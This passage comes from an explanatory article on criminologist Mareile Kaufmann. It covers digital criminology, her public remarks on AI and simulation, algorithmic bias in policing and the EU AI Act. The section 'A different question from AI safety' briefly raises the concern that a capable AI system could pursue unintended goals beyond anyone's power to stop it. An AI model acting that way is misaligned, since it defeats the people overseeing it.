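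In *An introduction to digital criminology*, Kaufmann and Lomell define the field as the study of how electronic digital devices, online and offline, spread through every area of crime and crime control. Cybercrime research is narrower and covers offences that happen online or that the internet makes easier. An electronic ankle tag on someone convicted of an ordinary assault would be largely irrelevant to cybercrime research, but it is a clear case for digital criminology because it changes how the state punishes and watches people. The editors also prefer not to start from a fixed list of crimes, because lawmakers are still deciding how to treat some harmful online behaviour and it is often unclear whether the user or the platform should be liable.

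The editors stress that much of this is old. "Digital" comes from *digitalis*, a finger's breadth, and came to mean separate, countable units. In this sense criminology was digital from the start. In the nineteenth century the statistician Adolphe Quetelet found regularities in the first crime rates and concluded that the causes of crime lay outside the individual's control. Alphonse Bertillon's method of identifying offenders by their body measurements was one of the first biometric systems in law enforcement. Sociologists of the Chicago School stuck pins in maps long before software displayed hot spots.

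Continuity matters to the editors because it means that criminologists already have some of the tools they need and should recognise old problems when they return. Critics called Lombroso's measurements discriminatory, and people now say the same of biometric systems. The history also makes it easier to question a company that presents profiling as a new invention.

But a definition broad enough to include an abacus covers almost any criminology that uses numbers. Kaufmann and Lomell deal with this problem partly by describing what electronic data "afford", meaning which actions they make easier or harder. People can store, search, transfer and trace such data on a scale that paper never allowed. Once officials have tools for prediction, they also come under pressure to prevent whatever the tools might have predicted.

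On its research pages, the department says that Kaufmann "is referred to as the creator" of digital criminology, and the committee for the 2023 award credited her with creating a new international field. She told Uniforum that it was "probably true that I named the baby", but that calling her the field's creator was a slight exaggeration because colleagues had worked on these subjects for years.

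Even the more modest claim is doubtful. Gregory Stratton, Anastasia Powell and Robin Cameron used the term in the title of a 2017 article that called for a "digital criminology", and published a book called *Digital Criminology* in 2018. Unless Kaufmann used the term earlier, they have the better claim to it. Her profile on the department's website more accurately describes her role as consolidating the field and shaping it further. The handbook, which includes an entry on hate crime by Cameron, Stratton and Powell, is good evidence of that.

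## Public statements on artificial intelligence and surveillance

Kaufmann has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence only occasionally, and mostly about how people build and use it. The University of Oslo lists the Biotechnology Advisory Board, the anti-discrimination ombud and the justice ministry among the Norwegian authorities that have consulted her research.

### Two interviews in 2021

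University World News, an online newspaper about higher education, interviewed Kaufmann about the need for an EU law to protect universities from large technology companies. The Nordic Research Council for Criminology announced the interview on 25 January 2021. Karen Maex, the rector of the University of Amsterdam, had called for such a law on 8 January. According to Research Professional News' *‘Digital University Act’ needed to limit power of digital technology companies*, Maex wanted universities to keep control of their research, teaching and data even as they relied more on private companies' digital infrastructure. Her proposed law would complement the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission had proposed a month earlier to protect consumers online.

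Kaufmann was probably responding to this proposal. The Council's announcement describes the interview's topic but is not evidence that she supported Maex's law. She likely had some sympathy for it, since she later criticised the police's similar dependence on private companies.

The second interview was for the podcast of Citizen D, a Slovenian organisation that promotes human and digital rights. The podcast's host, Domen Savič, invited Kaufmann after she gave a keynote at the Autumn School of Law and Technology. The podcast, called Državljan D in Slovenian, released the episode "Mareile Kaufmann and the future of policing" on 14 November 2021. They discussed trends in prediction algorithms, dataveillance and new DNA technologies, according to the University of Oslo's *Kaufmann interviewed by NGO Citizen D* (2022).

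The podcast's tagline was a question about whether automated policing was "fiction or boring dystopia". The programs Kaufmann studied were real, but people took part at every step, so neither description fits her research well. In her 2019 talk on algorithms in law enforcement, she had also raised problems of "digital literacies", or how well people understand the tools they use.

### The 2024 interview on AI and simulation

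Kaufmann's fullest public remarks on AI come from a 2024 interview with the University of Oslo. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK had run a feature on physicists and mathematicians who discuss how likely it is that we live in a computer game. The university asked Kaufmann, who had recently published *Making Information Matter*, whether we live in one. She joked that she might be a simulation herself, and added that she was certainly not a particle physicist or an information scientist. She left the question open and described three philosophical positions on what people are and what they can do, which she finds mixed together in public debate about AI, language models and simulation.

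Kaufmann traces the idea that people master matter to Descartes, who separated the mind from the body. In this view, the mind can control the body and other things by experimenting on them, while they stay passive. If this is right, people also master computers and information, and so would be wholly responsible for what computers do.

On the simulation view, people are a program that someone or something else runs. Kaufmann compared this to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows and take them for the world. She said the view leaves "little to no space" for ourselves or for things as we know them, so responsibility would seem to pass to whoever runs the program. She also argued that, at least by the standards of the mastery view, nobody could test the simulation hypothesis by experiment, presumably because the experimenter would be part of the program too.

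Other philosophers hold that life is becoming abstract information. In their view, physical objects turn into data, which anyone can copy, and people may be fundamentally abstract too. Some argue that the "infosphere", the whole environment of information, will eventually consume us. Digitisation then seems to happen to people, who can do little except adapt.

Kaufmann described these positions without adopting any of them. Her own view draws on Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher who wrote *Meeting the Universe Halfway*. Barad argues that people are always part of other matter, and that the two act together and shape each other. Kaufmann likes this theory because it "takes humans away from the center, but still allows them to act". In her view, people cannot master information, but they can influence how they live with it, and she wants them to take that role seriously. This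 view is similar to the idea of co-constitution in her policing research, but puts more emphasis on responsibility.

She supported this view with what she had seen when she "followed digital data around". Data always exist in something physical, such as wires, computers and storage devices. She cited research that attributes 1–2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions to data centres and networked devices. To her, this shows that data are material and that people have not mastered them, since they have not mastered the pollution.

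The emissions are good evidence that digital life is not leaving the physical world behind. They do not count against the simulation hypothesis, because a simulated world could contain simulated data centres and carbon dioxide. Kaufmann said that she had neither confirmed nor discredited any theory in the natural sciences. The emissions are weak evidence that people lack mastery, because companies may know how to reduce them but decide that it costs too much.

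The simulation view may also be more compatible with responsibility than she allows. Someone who learned that the world was a simulation would still have to decide whether to keep a promise, and breaking it would still hurt the other person.

### A different question from AI safety

Kaufmann was answering the question of whether people still have a part to play, and a responsibility, in a world full of powerful information technology. She observed that we are "a lot more charmed" by the idea of machines gaining consciousness than by the physical side of data. That is a fair comment on some popular writing about AI, but it does not address the main concern of people who worry about advanced AI, which is that a very capable system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and that no one could stop it. Such a system would not need to be conscious, and it could run on ordinary computers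 in a data centre.

Part of her argument even supports that worry. If people do not master the technologies they have now, they should not assume that they will control more capable ones. She also said that she did not question the power of AI. But "co-shaping" can mean that people decide nearly everything or very little, and safety depends on which. The physical side of AI could also matter here, because a government can inspect a data centre or cut off its electricity, though Kaufmann did not draw that conclusion.

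Kaufmann does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on whether AI could cause human extinction. Her statements from 2025 are academic and concern the police and the courts. She seems to have given no press interviews on AI in 2025 or 2026.

### Bias and private ownership

In their 2025 handbook introduction, Kaufmann and Lomell treat AI mainly as a way of analysing more data than people could handle. They write that courts now use it in making decisions, and that sentencing algorithms can discriminate in obvious and hidden ways.

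They argue that bias is unavoidable because people design and train algorithms, which "necessarily creates machinic bias and discrimination, whether positive or negative". More data and computing power have not made the analysis neutral. They list failures such as systems that cannot identify people with certain skin colours and algorithms that overlook some kinds of victim. They add that digital data consist of separate units and so cannot capture anything on a continuum. Developers therefore have to sort people into types, with a high risk that some categories are discriminatory.

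The argument about separate units is the weaker part. A computer can record height to the millimetre or risk on a scale of a thousand points, which is finer than most police decisions need. The crude categories usually come later, when someone decides whether to stop a person or leave them alone, and an officer without a computer faces the same choice.

The broader claim is true if bias means any effect of human choices on the result, but then it applies equally to every alternative. A police force needs to know whether a particular program treats people less fairly than its officers would without it. Giorgos Mattes, in the volume by Galis and colleagues, describes the hope that AI will produce less biased predictions by combining ordinary crime records with material such as video, which older software could not analyse. Adding video will not help much if the cameras are mostly in neighbourhoods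 that police already watch. A better argument for software is that researchers can run it on thousands of cases and measure its errors for each group, which is much harder to do with an officer's intuition.

That kind of test requires access to the technology, which private companies normally supply. Sweden's STATUS system, for example, runs under licence from the company Qlik. Kaufmann and Lomell warn that such companies often keep their data and methods as business secrets. Decisions that officers once made themselves then depend partly on a product that the police cannot fully examine. The companies also write the terms and conditions, so in effect they regulate digital behaviour that public law used to govern.

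A police force may still have good reasons to buy software. It may not be able to hire enough programmers, and a supplier with many customers has more chances to find faults. Police can also be secretive about systems they build themselves. A contract requiring the supplier to let independent researchers test the product could solve much of the problem.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to request a copy of the data an organisation holds on them, so Kaufmann and Lomell go too far when they write that individuals can no longer "own or even access" electronic data about themselves. But they are right that tracing all of it is hopeless in practice, and that using surveillance for security creates a loophole in privacy law.

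### The EU AI Act

Kaufmann and Lomell doubt that regulation will do much about these problems. Principles such as fairness and transparency are popular but hard to put into practice, and even the owners of a complex system may struggle to understand it. They say the EU's AI Act deals mainly with the risks of using AI and less with its development. They also question whether Europe can limit the influence of Silicon Valley and technology hubs in Africa and Asia.

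They objected specifically that the Act's list of unacceptable uses included the "biometric identification and categorisation of people". They wrote that this category was so broad that it would rule out many technologies already in use and hamper competition, though they thought both effects could be positive. They relied on the Commission's 2021 proposal and a 2023 European Parliament web page. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, and its prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, are much narrower.

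Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The ban concerns individuals, so it generally does not cover forecasts about places. A burglary program that uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, like some of those Kaufmann studied, would normally remain legal.

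The same article bans police from using live remote biometric identification, such as real-time facial recognition, in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand except in urgent cases. Searching recorded footage for a face is not banned but counts as high-risk.

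The Act also regulates the development of high-risk systems to some extent. Developers must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties address two of Kaufmann and Lomell's complaints, at least formally. The Act set a later starting date for these duties than for the bans.

In her afterword to the volume by Galis and colleagues, Kaufmann reports criticism of the Act by the legal scholars Irena Barkane and Lolita Buka. They argue that it is too weak because it does not clearly prohibit unacceptable predictive policing and leaves member states to set the rules for exceptional uses. They also point out that it does not cover national security, where police could even profile people by their personality traits. Kaufmann presents these as the two scholars' findings, but her closing question about loopholes suggests that she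 shares at least some of their concern.

Her research points to another difficulty with the Act, which treats objective facts as a safeguard against profiling even though police databases contain only what officers chose to record. An entry that a young man was "seen with" a gang member could look like a verifiable fact and still reflect where officers chose to patrol.

Even so, there is a reasonable case for the Act's approach. A complete ban on live facial recognition would also prevent police from using it to find an abducted child, and a judge can weigh that need against the intrusion on everyone who walks past the camera. Narrow prohibitions are also easier to enforce than a ban so broad that much existing technology would violate it. But this case depends on the technology working. The Swedish government wants police to be able to use real-time facial recognition soon, but a Malmö study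 reported in March 2026 by forskning.se's *Forskning om kriminalitet* found little research showing that it helps them solve crimes.
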